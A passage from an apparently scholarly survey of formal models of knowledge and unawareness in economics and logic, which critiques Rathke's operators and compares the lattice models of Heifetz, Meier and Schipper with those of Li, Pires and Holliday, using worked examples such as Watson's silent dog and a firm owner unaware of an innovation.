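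The repair does not change U₂ for any of the sixteen events, so U₂({a}) is still {c, d} and U₂({c, d}) is still {c}. At d, Watson is unaware of the human intruder but aware of {c, d}, the event that he is unaware of the human intruder. AU introspection fails at d because he knows Ω there, as in the original model. K₂ removes necessitation at c, but the failure occurs at d.

This happens whenever P satisfies the conditions for truth and positive introspection. An agent outside D then considers only states outside D possible, so the model splits into two parts that do not affect each other. Deleting D leaves an ordinary state-space model in which necessitation holds and knowledge is the standard K. Restoring D adds states in which the agent knows nothing, without changing her knowledge or unawareness in the other states. In the repaired example, deleting c gives back Watson's original three-state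 model, with d as the silent state.

For AU introspection to hold as well, the model restricted to the states outside D must have no unawareness. A partition there is enough, as in Ann's case, where U₂(E) = {faint} for every event E and all three axioms hold. If Watson also reasoned that he would have heard the dog at a and the cat at b, he would reduce P(d) to {d}, and the model outside D would become a partition too. He would then no longer be unaware on the silent night, only when asleep.

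### Does K₂ escape the 1998 theorem?

Dekel and colleagues derive U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) from the three axioms. With K₂, ¬K(Ω) is D instead of the empty set, so unawareness is possible. To this extent the claim in the abstract is right, and K₂ gives a general way to build models that satisfy all three axioms and have some unawareness. Watson's sleep is an example, provided that he is fully aware whenever he is awake.

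But the quoted result, that an unaware agent must be aware of everything, is only the half of Theorem 1 that assumes necessitation. The other half assumes monotonicity, and K₂ is monotone for every P. So if the axioms hold, an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. In the core, she does know nothing and is unaware of every event, the outcome Dekel and colleagues regarded as trivial. K₂ also satisfies weak necessitation, so their Theorem 2 leads to the same conclusion without using monotonicity.

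Choosing a different unawareness operator does not help. The theorem applies to any U that satisfies the axioms together with K₂, so every U(E) must lie inside D even if we don't use the infinite definition. We can still call the agent aware of some events at states in D, although she knows nothing there.

Outside the core, an agent can know some events and be unaware of others only if an axiom fails. If truth holds, that axiom is always AU introspection, and it fails at the state where she is unaware. Fritz and Lederman defend standard models by imposing the axioms only at real states, those representing situations the analyst wants to describe. That defence does not work here, because the silent night is one of those situations and AU introspection fails there.

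Rathke replies that neither branch leads to a contradiction. In the core, AU introspection holds and the chain of inclusions ends in D, which need not be empty. In the wider set, AU introspection fails, so the chain cannot begin. Both statements are correct, but consistency was not in doubt, since Watson's original model is consistent, and so is any model in which the agent is aware of everything. The 1998 theorem limits the kinds of unawareness that can satisfy the axioms, and both branches fall within that limit. Either the agent is unaware of everything and the axioms hold, or the agent is unaware of some things and AU introspection fails in the way that Dekel and colleagues originally objected to. None of these models has a state in which the agent knows some things, is unaware of others and satisfies all three axioms.

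K₁ does a little better here because it allows such a person in the model with the fire, but it violates monotonicity. With the same P, D is empty and K₂ is the standard operator, so AU introspection fails. If we set P(c) = ∅ instead, K₂ satisfies the axioms, but Watson no longer knows that the house is not burning, although he can see that it isn't.

### In defence of total unawareness

Arguably, the only unawareness that events can represent is unawareness of everything, in which case Rathke's core set would be no worse than the alternatives. Fritz and Lederman prove a theorem of this sort from two assumptions that many writers accept. The first is that an agent who is aware of the negation of an event is aware of the event, and the second is that an agent who is aware of a conjunction is aware of both its parts.

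Suppose an agent is aware of some event E. Since E = E ∩ Ω, she is aware of Ω, and therefore of its negation, ∅. But ∅ = ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so she is aware of every event. The proof uses a single state and does not involve knowledge, so it applies to any knowledge operator.

An agent in the core satisfies both assumptions because she is aware of nothing. Watson on the silent night violates the assumption about conjunctions. He is aware of {d}, the event that he is awake and nobody has broken in, but unaware of {a, d} and {b, d}, whose conjunction is {d}. If awareness of a conjunction requires awareness of its parts, his awareness is incoherent and only the core is left.

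Fritz and Lederman take the theorem as a reason to question the assumption about conjunctions. They distinguish three notions of awareness: attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. They argue that two of these do not satisfy the assumption. Their inspector in the Sherlock Holmes story has all the concepts he needs to think about a silent dog, but he does not attend to its silence. He knows a good deal about the case he is working on, so a modeler has no reason to choose a state in which he considers nothing possible.

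A better defence of K₂ is that Ω need not describe the whole world. Suppose the states describe only AIDS, for example whether it exists and how it spreads. For the doctor who practised before anyone had conceived of the disease, P(ω) = ∅ would mean that she has never thought of the topic. She would know nothing about it and be unaware of every event in the model, including the event that AIDS either exists or does not. This describes her roughly as we want, and it does not imply that she is unaware of what day it is, because the model contains no events about days.

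The defence fails once the model covers two topics. Suppose there are four states, one for each combination of flu and AIDS being present or absent, and the doctor has a reliable test for flu. If she considers possible the two states that agree with her test, her information is a partition. She knows whether there is flu, but she also knows that she does not know whether there is AIDS, so she is aware of AIDS. If we set P(ω) = ∅ to make her unaware of AIDS, she no longer knows the result of her own test. K₂ allows no intermediate case, since P(ω) is either empty or not. Enlarging P(ω), as in Watson's model, can produce partial unawareness, but AU introspection then fails.

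An empty P(ω) is also hard to use in economics, where unawareness matters mainly because it affects choices. Geanakoplos's bettor decides by comparing the probabilities of winning and losing among the states she considers possible. If she considers none possible, she has no probabilities to compare, and we cannot say whether she accepts the bet. Similarly, the house buyer who did not foresee the driveway regulations signed a contract because he had some possibilities in mind, such as a finished house with a driveway where he wanted it, and a model of his mistake has to include them.

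## Rathke's 2026 result: knowledge with truth and monotonicity but no necessitation

K₁ and K₂ both subtract states from the standard operator. In an April 2026 preprint, Rathke instead takes a knowledge operator K as given, with no possibility correspondence behind it, and assumes only truth and monotonicity. Without necessitation, K(Ω) may be smaller than Ω. He concludes that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything.

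### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem is K(¬K(Ω)) = ∅, which means that the agent never knows that she does not know Ω. The proof takes two lines:

- K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), by truth.
- K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ K(Ω), by monotonicity, because ¬K(Ω) ⊆ Ω.

No state lies in both K(Ω) and its complement, so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty.

The proof needs both assumptions. Without truth, an agent can be certain that she is in a state where she knows nothing, as in the two-state example from the discussion of K₂. Without monotonicity, she can know that she does not know Ω. Suppose there are two states, a and b, and she knows Ω only at a and {b} only at b. Then {b} is the event that she does not know Ω, and she knows this event at b.

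Philosophers have a more general version of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) presents a proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. An anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church, had sent him the earliest version in 1945. The proof shows that nobody can know a conjunction of the form "p, and nobody knows p". Anyone who knew it would know p, but would also know that nobody knows p, which contradicts this because whatever is known must be true.

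The same reasoning gives K(E ∩ ¬K(E)) = ∅ for every event E. The owner of the firm can never know "there will be a lawsuit and I do not know it". Rathke's theorem is the case E = Ω, where E ∩ ¬K(E) is ¬K(Ω).

For other events, the agent can often know ¬K(E). On a snowy day, Ann knows that she does not know whether something is falling from the sky. Rathke proves that Ω is the only event E for which ¬K(E) ⊆ E. By truth, the agent does not know E in any state outside E, so ¬K(E) always contains ¬E and can lie inside E only if ¬E is empty.

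### Which operators satisfy the assumptions

K₂ is always monotone, so it fits Rathke's framework whenever it satisfies truth. Since ¬K₂(Ω) is D, the set of states where the agent considers nothing possible, the theorem becomes K₂(D) = ∅. In the example where Ann may faint, she never knows {faint}. The standard operator also fits the framework whenever it satisfies truth, but ¬K(Ω) is then empty, so the theorem reduces to K(∅) = ∅. K₁ fits the framework in Watson's three-state model but not in the model with the fire, where it violates monotonicity.

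The framework also includes operators that violate conjunction, which no possibility correspondence generates, even with the definition of K₂. Suppose that in state a Watson finds a broken window, so he knows that there was some intruder, {a, b}. He also notices that the cat is quiet, so he knows that there was no dog, {a, c}. If he has not put the two together, he does not know {a}. Suppose also that he knows only Ω at b and c. Truth and monotonicity then hold, but conjunction fails at a. If Ω is finite and every subset is an event, operators that violate conjunction are the only ones that the 2026 framework adds to K₂, because any operator that satisfies truth, monotonicity and conjunction is K₂ for some P.

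If we also assume positive introspection, K(Ω) has a simple description. *Epistemic foundations for set-algebraic representations of knowledge* (Fukuda 2019) shows that an agent's knowledge satisfies truth, monotonicity and positive introspection exactly when a collection of events summarizes it. K(E) is then the largest event in the collection that lies inside E. For Ann, who may faint, the collection is ∅, {rain}, {sun, snow} and {sun, rain, snow}. K(Ω) is the largest event in the collection, so necessitation fails exactly when Ω is not in it.

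Rathke defends the framework by citing results that logics with truth and monotonicity are sound and complete for topological models, meaning they prove exactly the sentences that hold in all such models. But the usual topological models do not fit, because they satisfy necessitation. In them K(E) is the interior of E, and the interior of the whole space is the whole space. The relevant theorem concerns neighbourhood models, which list, for each state, the events the agent knows there. *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues, 2020) states it for a family of logics that includes the logic with just truth and monotonicity.

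Rathke also attributes the failure of necessitation to states ω that are not in P(ω). Such states cannot cause the failure under the standard definition of knowledge, which gives K(Ω) = Ω for every P, so the definition has to change as well, as it does for K₂. Dalmonte and colleagues describe models with a definition of that form, which go back to Saul Kripke and include a set of "non-normal" worlds. If we read their modal operator as knowledge, the agent knows nothing at a non-normal world, and elsewhere she knows whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. The set D contains the non-normal worlds of K₂.

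### Does not knowing Ω mean not knowing everything?

Rathke argues that the agent cannot know whether she knows everything. Either ¬K(Ω) is empty, or there are states where she fails to know Ω. In both cases K(¬K(Ω)) is empty, so reflecting on her lack of knowledge gives her the same result, and she cannot tell which case she is in.

The last step treats knowing Ω as knowing everything, which Tada distinguishes. Rathke says that necessitation would give the agent full information about every state. He explains the corresponding principle of modal logic as the claim that a true proposition is necessarily true. Applied to knowledge, that claim would be E ⊆ K(E) for every event E, meaning the agent knows every truth. Fitch's proof derives this absurd conclusion from the thesis that all truths are knowable. Necessitation is much weaker because it requires only that the agent know what the logic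 can prove.

If "everything" means every true event, an agent whose knowledge satisfies truth and monotonicity can know whether she knows everything. Ann does in the version where she cannot faint. When it rains, she knows the exact state and therefore every true event, including {rain}. She knows every true event only when it rains, so {rain} is the event that she knows everything. In sun or snow she knows {sun, snow}, the event that she does not know everything.

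More generally, if Ω is finite and every subset is an event, an agent who knows everything always knows that she does. If she knows {ω} at ω, then by monotonicity she also knows every event that contains ω, including the event that she knows everything. An agent who does not know everything may fail to realise it. Watson, for example, knows everything at a and b, so in the silent state he cannot rule out that he knows everything.

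By monotonicity, an agent who knows any event also knows Ω, which is the step that gives the second half of the 1998 Theorem 1. So ¬K(Ω) is exactly the set of states where she knows nothing, and Rathke's theorem means that an agent never knows that she knows nothing. This is correct, since knowing it would be knowing something, but it is a much smaller limitation than the one in his title.

The claim that introspection cannot separate the two cases also fails. K(¬K(Ω)) is empty in both, but K(K(Ω)) differs. If K(Ω) = Ω, then K(K(Ω)) = Ω, so in every state the agent knows that she knows Ω. If K(Ω) is smaller than Ω, then by truth K(K(Ω)) is also smaller than Ω. Rathke notes only that K(K(Ω)) lies inside K(Ω) and does not compare the two cases.

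If K also satisfies positive introspection, the agent knows that she knows Ω wherever she knows it, and in every other state she knows nothing. So there is no state where she knows something but is unsure whether she knows Ω. Rathke does not assume positive introspection, and without it there can be such a state. One is state d in Rathke's 2024 example, where Watson lies awake and thinks he might be asleep. Changing P(d) to restore positive introspection removes his uncertainty, but the theorem holds both before and after the change.

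A person can be unsure whether there are things she has never thought of. This is hard to represent with events, but sentences can represent it. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, give each state its own vocabulary. If every state the agent considers possible has a larger vocabulary than hers, she knows that she is unaware of something. Their example is a primary-care physician who knows that specialists are aware of treatments she has never heard of. If none of those states has a larger vocabulary, she knows that she is aware of everything. If some do and others don't, she is uncertain whether she is aware of everything.

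### The learning example

Rathke next argues that learning does not help. Let K⁻ be the agent's knowledge operator at an earlier stage and K⁺ her operator at a later one. Both satisfy truth and monotonicity, and she forgets nothing, so K⁻(E) ⊆ K⁺(E) for every event. At first she never knows some event E, so K⁻(E) = ∅. Then she learns it, so K⁺(E) is not empty. According to Rathke, she now knows that she did not know everything before:

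K⁺(¬K⁻(Ω)) ≠ ∅.

But the theorem applies again at the later stage, so K⁺(¬K⁺(Ω)) = ∅. He concludes that she cannot know whether there is anything left to learn.

The displayed claim does not follow from K⁻(E) = ∅. A footnote supplies the missing assumption, E ∩ K⁻(Ω) = ∅. The new event E is then a subset of ¬K⁻(Ω), so K⁺(E) ⊆ K⁺(¬K⁻(Ω)) by monotonicity. Since K⁺(E) is not empty, neither is K⁺(¬K⁻(Ω)).

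This assumption is far stronger than not having known E, because it requires that in every state where E is true, the agent previously knew nothing at all. Ordinary learning does not satisfy it. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the agent lifts the cup and sees heads. Before, she never knew {heads}, but she always knew that the coin showed heads or tails, so K⁻(Ω) = Ω. Therefore ¬K⁻(Ω) is empty, and she never knows it. She does know that she has learned something, but the event she knows is ¬K⁻({heads}), that she did not know the coin showed heads.

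The assumption does hold for someone regaining consciousness. Suppose that in the state "faint" Ann faints at noon, and that by one o'clock she has come round and knows what happened. Let E = {faint}. At noon K⁻(Ω) = {sun, rain, snow}, which does not overlap with E. At one o'clock K⁺(E) = E, so in that state she knows that she knew nothing at noon. But K⁺(Ω) = Ω at one o'clock, so in every state she knows that she knows Ω. If "everything" means Ω, as in Rathke's reading, she then knows that there is nothing left to learn.

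For the doctor, the assumption would mean that in every state where AIDS exists, she knew nothing before she learned of it, not even what day it was. The example therefore fits waking up better than discovering a new disease.

### Can K(Ω) replace an awareness operator?

At the end of the paper, Rathke observes that truth and monotonicity imply

K(E) ⊆ E ∩ K(Ω).

Rathke compares K(Ω) to the awareness set in other models and cautiously suggests that knowledge itself might represent awareness, in which case models would not need a separate awareness operator.

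Explicit knowledge satisfies a similar inclusion, X(E) ⊆ E ∩ A(E), when K satisfies truth, but A(E) varies with E, while K(Ω) is one fixed set. If we used K(Ω) in place of A(E) for every event, then in each state the agent would be aware of every event or of none. When the firm's owner knows that there is a lawsuit, she knows Ω, so she would also count as aware of the innovation she has never thought of.

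This choice of awareness is at least consistent, since setting U(E) = ¬K(Ω) for every E satisfies all three 1998 axioms and weak necessitation. Plausibility holds because the agent knows nothing at states in ¬K(Ω), AU introspection holds because U(U(E)) equals U(E), and KU introspection is exactly Rathke's theorem. This U is also the largest unawareness operator that satisfies the axioms together with K, because the axioms imply U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). But it is the total unawareness that Dekel and colleagues regarded as trivial.

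Knowledge can represent awareness in other frameworks. Halpern and Rêgo define awareness of φ as knowing "φ or not φ". In their model this sentence is true only in states whose vocabulary includes φ. If the owner considers possible some states whose vocabulary lacks the innovation, she does not know "there will be an innovation or there will not", though she knows the same tautology about the lawsuit. They prove that this definition agrees with a separately specified list of the sentences she is aware of if the list meets the two usual restrictions and every basic proposition she is unaware of is missing from the vocabulary of at least one state she considers possible. The separate list is then unnecessary, which is the simplification Rathke wants.

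On a standard state space, the same definition makes awareness of E equal to K(E ∪ ¬E). Since E ∪ ¬E = Ω for every event E, awareness of every event is K(Ω), so awareness cannot differ between events. Halpern and Rêgo allow it to differ by letting a sentence lack a truth value in some states, but this gives up the real-states assumption.

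## Models that give the agent a smaller state space

An event can also lack a truth value in some states if the model contains more than one state space. The agent then reasons in a less detailed space than the modeller's, with states that leave out whatever she has never thought of. Dekel and colleagues sketched this idea with one real and one subjective state, and Modica and Rustichini developed it for a single agent in 1999. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's *Interactive Unawareness* (2004, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006) extended it to any number of agents and removed the explicit language that earlier versions needed. Economists now apply this model more than any other model of unawareness.

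### Spaces, projections and events

The model has several separate state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. If one space is richer than another, a projection maps each state in the richer space to the state in the poorer space that remains when we delete the extra vocabulary, and every state in the poorer space is the projection of at least one richer state. The order is a complete lattice, so for any collection of spaces there is a poorest space that can express everything they can, and a richest space whose descriptions all of them can express. We write Σ for the set of all states in all spaces.

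Only some subsets of Σ count as events. To build an event, we take a set B of states in one space S and add every state in a richer space that projects into B. Heifetz and colleagues write the result as B↑ and call S its base space. The negation of B↑ is (S \ B)↑, which we build in the same way from the other states of S. A state whose space cannot express the event therefore belongs neither to the event nor to its negation. If S(E) is the base space of E, then

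E ∪ ¬E = S(E)↑,

which contains only the states in S(E) and in richer spaces. So "E or not E" is usually smaller than Σ.

The negation of S↑ contains no states. The model has a separate empty event ∅_S for each space S to record which vocabulary the event came from, and the negation of ∅_S is S↑ again.

As before, P(ω) is the set of states that the agent considers possible at ω. It is never empty, and all its states lie in one space, which may be poorer than the space of ω but not richer. P(ω) must contain the projection of ω into that space, and at every state in P(ω) she must consider the same states possible as at ω. Three further conditions ensure that if we delete some vocabulary from a state, she neither learns nor forgets anything that the remaining vocabulary can express, and her awareness of those things stays the same.

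Knowledge is defined in the standard way, except that if the agent never knows E, then K(E) is the empty event of E's base space. Unawareness is defined by the two-step definition, using the new negation.

### The owner in two spaces

The firm's owner in the earlier example has found out whether there will be a lawsuit (p) but has never thought of an innovation (q). In the full space, as before, state a has both the lawsuit and the innovation, b has only the lawsuit, c has only the innovation, and d has neither. The small space consists of s, where there is a lawsuit, and t, where there is not. The projection sends a and b to s, and c and d to t. The owner considers only s possible at a, b and s, and only t possible at c, d and t.

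| Event E | States in E | Base space | K(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | {a, b, s} | small | {a, b, s} | ∅ |
| p or not p | {a, b, c, d, s, t} | small | {a, b, c, d, s, t} | ∅ |
| q | {a, c} | full | ∅ | {a, b, c, d} |
| q or not q | {a, b, c, d} | full | ∅ | {a, b, c, d} |
| p, and q or not q | {a, b} | full | ∅ | {a, b, c, d} |

At a, the owner knows p and knows "p or not p". She never knows q, since neither s nor t lies in {a, c}. The event that she does not know q is {a, b, c, d}, because q is defined only in the full space. Neither s nor t lies in this event, so she does not know that she does not know q, and she is unaware of q. For the same reason, she does not know "q or not q". At s and t, she is neither aware nor unaware of q, because q is not defined there.

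Unlike in the model that subtracted unawareness on the full space alone, the owner knows the tautology about the lawsuit but not the one about the innovation.

This result depends on the lattice's negation. Suppose we treat all six states as one ordinary Ω and use the ordinary complement. The event that she does not know q contains all six states, so she knows it and is aware of q. She is then aware of every event. Truth also fails, because at a she knows {s, t}, which does not contain a. Heifetz and colleagues make the same point about flattening their model. In the lattice, {s, t} is not an event, because an event that contains s and t must also contain the four states that project to them.

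### What happens to the 1998 theorem

Heifetz and colleagues prove that their operator satisfies truth, monotonicity, conjunction and positive introspection. It satisfies negative introspection wherever the agent is aware of the event. Two of their results concern necessitation:

- Necessitation: K(Σ) = Σ.
- Weak necessitation: A(E) = K(S(E)↑).

The second result is Dekel and colleagues' weak necessitation with S(E)↑ in place of Ω and an equality in place of an inclusion. It means that an agent is aware of E exactly when she knows "E or not E".

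The three axioms of 1998 also hold, and the steps of the old proof remain valid:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(S(E)↑) = U(E).

In the standard model the chain ends in ¬K(Ω), which is empty by necessitation. Here KU introspection gives K(U(E)) = ∅_S(E), whose negation is S(E)↑ instead of Σ. By weak necessitation, ¬K(S(E)↑) = U(E), so the chain ends in U(E), which can be any size.

In the half of the theorem that assumes monotonicity, the conclusion no longer follows either. An agent who is unaware of q does not know "q or not q", so by monotonicity she knows no event that lies inside it. But p contains s, which lies outside "q or not q", so she can know p while she is unaware of q.

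The lattice also blocks Fritz and Lederman's argument that an agent who is aware of anything is aware of everything. They start from the equation E = E ∩ Ω. In the owner's case, the counterpart of E ∩ Ω would be the intersection of p with "q or not q", which is {a, b}, while p is {a, b, s}. Heifetz and colleagues can therefore keep both of that argument's assumptions, about negations and conjunctions, and still have partial unawareness.

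All this depends on giving up the real-states assumption. Someone who looks only at the full space would instead say that event sufficiency fails, because p and "p and (q or not q)" are true in the same two states there, yet the owner knows the first and is unaware of the second.

### Does the lattice restrict necessitation?

Rathke holds that any unawareness violates necessitation, whatever the knowledge operator. On that view, a model with a smaller space can only succeed by restricting necessitation to what the agent can describe. This is partly correct. The owner does not know "q or not q", and Heifetz and colleagues point out the same failure in their own example with p and q. In general, for every space S,

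K(S↑) = S↑ \ U(S↑).

This is Rathke's R necessitation with S↑ in place of Ω. But K(Σ) = Σ always holds, even though the owner is unaware of q in four of the six states. Unawareness is therefore compatible with necessitation itself, but it violates the stronger requirement that she know the tautologies of every space.

On a single state space, R necessitation applies only to Ω, so an owner who is unaware of the innovation also fails to know the tautology about the lawsuit. In the lattice, the equation holds separately for each space, so she still knows that tautology. Restricting necessitation would achieve little without the change in negation, which makes the tautologies about the lawsuit and the innovation different events.

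Rathke (2025), in *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces*, argues that having a different empty event for each space violates the axioms of set theory, which allow only one empty set. The objection does not apply if an event is a pair of a set of states and a base space, as Rathke himself defines it, because pairs with the same set but different base spaces are different pairs. With his single empty set, the negation of "q or not q" contains every state, so it is true even where "q or not q" is true. If the negation of "the owner knows q" also contained every state, she would know that she does not know q, and her unawareness of q would disappear as it does in the flattened model.

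### Why several spaces are useful in economics

The owner can base a decision on her smaller space. Heifetz and colleagues show this with the potential buyer who has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. In their version, the firm is worth 100, the lawsuit and the innovation would each change its value by 10, and neither person knows whether either will happen.

At a price of 100, the buyer, who thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110, strictly prefers to buy, and the owner, who thinks it is worth 90 or 100, strictly prefers to sell. Neither finds the other's behavior suspicious, because each believes the other has thought of neither event and values the firm at exactly 100. To represent these beliefs, the model must include a fourth space in which neither event can be expressed. Both are willing to trade in every state of every space, so their willingness is common knowledge.

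A standard model cannot produce this trade if truth holds. Suppose it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, meaning that neither considers a loss possible. Then there is an event in which both are always willing and neither ever considers a state outside the event possible. By truth, each agent considers the actual state possible, so at every state in the event the buyer's willingness implies that the firm is worth at least 100, and the owner's implies that it is worth at most 100. The firm is therefore worth exactly 100 throughout the event, and neither agent strictly prefers to trade.

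### Li's model: a space built from questions

*Information Structures with Unawareness* (Li 2008), a working paper published as an article in 2009, starts with a list of yes-or-no questions instead of a lattice. A full state answers all of them. At each full state the agent has awareness information, which is the set of questions she has in mind, and factual information, which is a set of full states. Her subjective state space consists of all possible combinations of answers to those questions, and the states she considers possible are the projections of her factual information into that space.

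Li illustrates this with another version of the Watson story, in which someone has stolen a horse and the dog in the stable did not bark. The only question is whether there was an intruder. The dog's silence rules an intruder out, so Watson's factual information contains only the state with no intruder. But the question has not occurred to him, so his subjective space has a single state, which records nothing except that he exists. He does not know that there either was an intruder or was not. If someone asks him whether there could have been one, his space grows to two states, and the information he already had excludes one of them, so he learns that there was no intruder.

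In Li's model, the agent knows E at a state if she is aware of every question E concerns and E is true in every state her factual information allows. This is standard knowledge minus unawareness, so Li's operator is a form of explicit knowledge. Subtraction allows partial unawareness here because each event includes the questions it concerns. "It is raining" and "it is raining, and I either have a hearing problem or do not" are therefore different events, even though they are true in the same full states. The drawback, as in Fagin and Halpern's model, is that the agent can know a conclusion that follows only from facts she is unaware of.

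Necessitation becomes subjective necessitation: at every full state, the agent knows her own subjective space. She therefore knows every tautology that concerns only questions she has in mind. Li describes this as equivalent to the weak necessitation that Dekel and colleagues discuss for propositions. Monotonicity also changes, so that if E implies F, an agent who knows E also knows F as long as F involves no questions beyond those in E.

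Neither property depends on the structure of her information. Truth and positive introspection follow if her factual information is a partition and she has the same questions in mind at every state in a cell. Negative introspection then holds for exactly the events she is aware of.

In Li's model, K(E) is an event in the full space, so an agent who is unaware of even one thing could never know K(E), and she would not know that she knows E. Li therefore computes the agent's higher-order knowledge inside her subjective space and then translates the result back to the full space. In the lattice model, K(E) has the same base space as E, so we can apply K repeatedly without this step.

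The two models also treat the influence of unnoticed facts differently. In another of Li's examples, Charlie can tell whether it is raining except when he has a hearing problem, and he is never aware of the problem. The two full states with rain become the same state when we delete the question about his hearing, so in the lattice model an agent whose vocabulary lacks that question must consider the same states possible in both. Heifetz and colleagues can still represent Charlie by splitting "rain" into a state where he knows whether it is raining and one where he does not. Their example with p and q uses this method, and its full space has 36 states, nine combinations of knowledge and awareness for each of the four combinations of facts.

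### Pires: an agent who builds her own Ω

Pires works with propositions and models awareness separately from knowledge. Pires assumes truth and positive introspection as axioms, along with two axioms about awareness. An agent who is unaware of a proposition knows neither it nor its negation, and an agent who is aware of a proposition but does not know it knows that she does not. Pires proves Modica and Rustichini's two-step definition from these axioms.

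Pires also proves that the possibility correspondence on the modeller's Ω is a partition. This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent with a partition is never unaware of anything, because that result assumed that the agent knows whatever holds in every state she considers possible, and this assumption fails for Pires's agent. She considers possible only states where she is aware of the same propositions as in the actual one. If she is unaware of the innovation, "she is unaware of the innovation" is therefore true in all of them, but she does not know it, because she would have to be aware of the innovation to know it.

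The agent also knows the axioms and what a state is, so she can construct a state space of her own. In Pires's example, each of the modeller's states specifies whether it is sunny in Boston, Lisbon and Paris, and the agent is aware only of the question about Boston. She does not know the answer, so she considers two states possible, one with sun in Boston and one without. Each corresponds to four of the modeller's states, one for each combination of weather in Lisbon and Paris.

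She also knows that there are propositions she is unaware of. Her states therefore include general placeholders, such as "I am aware of some proposition about the world that I am now unaware of". These let her imagine being better informed without naming what she would then know.

Pires does not assume necessitation. The agent knows the rules of propositional logic and draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so she knows the tautologies she can state in her own space. If she is unaware of "it is sunny in Lisbon", the axioms do not settle whether she knows "it is sunny in Lisbon or it is not". They require an agent who is aware of two propositions to be aware of their conjunction, but they do not require the converse, so they allow her to be aware of a compound sentence and unaware of its parts.

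Learning has a natural description in this model. Pires assumes that the agent never forgets what she knows and proves that she then never loses awareness, because awareness amounts to knowledge about her own knowledge. When she first thinks of Lisbon, each of her old states splits into finer ones. The same would happen to a doctor who learns of AIDS, and the doctor could have known a good deal beforehand, which Rathke's account of learning does not allow.

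### Partial states with a single Ω

Wesley Holliday's *A partial-state space model of unawareness* keeps a single Ω and adds partial states to it. A partial state leaves some matters open, and other states refine it by settling them. In the simplest example, again about Watson, the state m leaves open whether the dog barked, and the states "bark" and "silence" refine it.

Negation again differs from the ordinary complement. A state belongs to ¬E if none of its refinements, including itself, belongs to E. So m belongs neither to {bark} nor to its negation, {silence}. But Holliday also changes the meaning of "or". A state belongs to "E or F" if, however we refine it, we can refine it further into a state of E or of F. Since every way of settling m leads to a bark or to silence, m belongs to "bark or silence", so that event is the whole of Ω. This does not hold in the lattice model. Holliday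 considers this a defect of the lattice, because its events violate ordinary laws of logic. For example, the conjunction of p with "p or q" ought to be p, but for the owner it is {a, b}, not {a, b, s}.

A separate correspondence lists the states that the agent can conceive of at each state. She is aware of an event if she can apply the distinction between it and its negation to every state she can conceive of. Watson can conceive of all three states when the dog barks, but only of m in the silent state, where he therefore cannot distinguish a bark from its absence. Knowledge is again implicit knowledge minus unawareness.

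| Event E | K(E) | ¬K(E) | K¬K(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | Ω | Ω | ∅ |
| {bark} | {bark} | {silence} | ∅ | {silence} |
| {silence} | ∅ | Ω | Ω | {silence} |
| Ω | Ω | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

Truth and necessitation hold in every model of this kind, and the agent is always aware of Ω. Monotonicity holds only for conclusions she is aware of. Holliday does not require introspection in general, but in this example Watson knows what he knows.

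The three axioms together imply the general limit on subtraction, U(E) ⊆ U(Ω). Here U(Ω) is empty, yet Watson is unaware of {silence} in the silent state, so at least one axiom must fail. Plausibility fails because he knows in that state that he does not know {silence}. The other two axioms hold. Holliday replaces plausibility with Nontrivial Plausibility. Under this axiom, an agent who is unaware of E still does not know E. If there is some state where she knows E, she must also fail to know that she does not know it. Watson never knows {silence}, so this second requirement does not apply to it.

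Holliday defends the change by distinguishing events from sentences. The event that Watson does not know {silence} is Ω, and Watson knows Ω, but he need not think of it as a fact about his own ignorance. Holliday also argues that the original axiom is too strong. His example is the event "there is fraud, and the investor has thought of fraud but does not know that there is any". The investor can never know this event, by Fitch's reasoning, so the event that he does not know it is Ω, which he always knows. Plausibility then implies that every investor is aware of the original event, even one who has never thought of fraud.

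But this argument also depends on necessitation, and the lattice model avoids its conclusion without weakening plausibility. In that model, the event "the investor does not know about the fraud" lies only in spaces that can express fraud, and an investor who has never thought of fraud does not know that event. The argument is therefore a reason to weaken plausibility only for someone who has already decided to keep a single Ω.

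Holliday's case for a separate awareness correspondence is stronger. Suppose an investor wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable. He does not know that it is, and he does not know that he does not know, so the two-step definition counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has thought about it a great deal. The lattice model uses the same definition and avoids the error only because its agents never have false beliefs of this kind.

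The partial states depart less from the standard model than they appear to. In the Watson example, the four events combine exactly like the subsets of the two-state space {bark, silence}. On that space, K is the operator from Geanakoplos's ozone model, with the bark in place of the gamma rays, and U is what the two-step definition gives for {bark}, extended to its negation. The partial state m adds no events, but it makes U easier to specify, because the modeller lists the states the agent can conceive of instead of the events she is aware of. In Holliday's example of a game in which one player is unaware of a move by the other, 37 partial states are enough to represent awareness of more than a million events.

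## Keeping the standard operator and weakening the axioms on unawareness

Holliday keeps a single state space by adding partial states and weakening plausibility. Two other replies leave the states, negation and K unchanged. One gives up AU introspection, and the other keeps all three of the 1998 axioms but requires them only at some states. Under both, Watson can keep his original possibility correspondence.

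### Giving up AU introspection

Van Zandt argues that KU introspection follows from plausibility and a truthful possibility correspondence, so a modeller who keeps both can give up only AU introspection. Dekel and colleagues therefore see the main conflict as one between AU introspection and possibility correspondences.

The conflict is worse than a few awkward examples. Plausibility, applied to the event U(E), gives

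U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

So under every plausible U, the agent is aware in every state of the event that she is unaware of E. AU introspection therefore fails wherever she is unaware of anything, and Watson on the silent night is a typical example.

Anyone who keeps plausibility has to accept that Watson really is aware of U({a}). Holliday weakens plausibility, which makes it possible to dismiss this awareness as empty.

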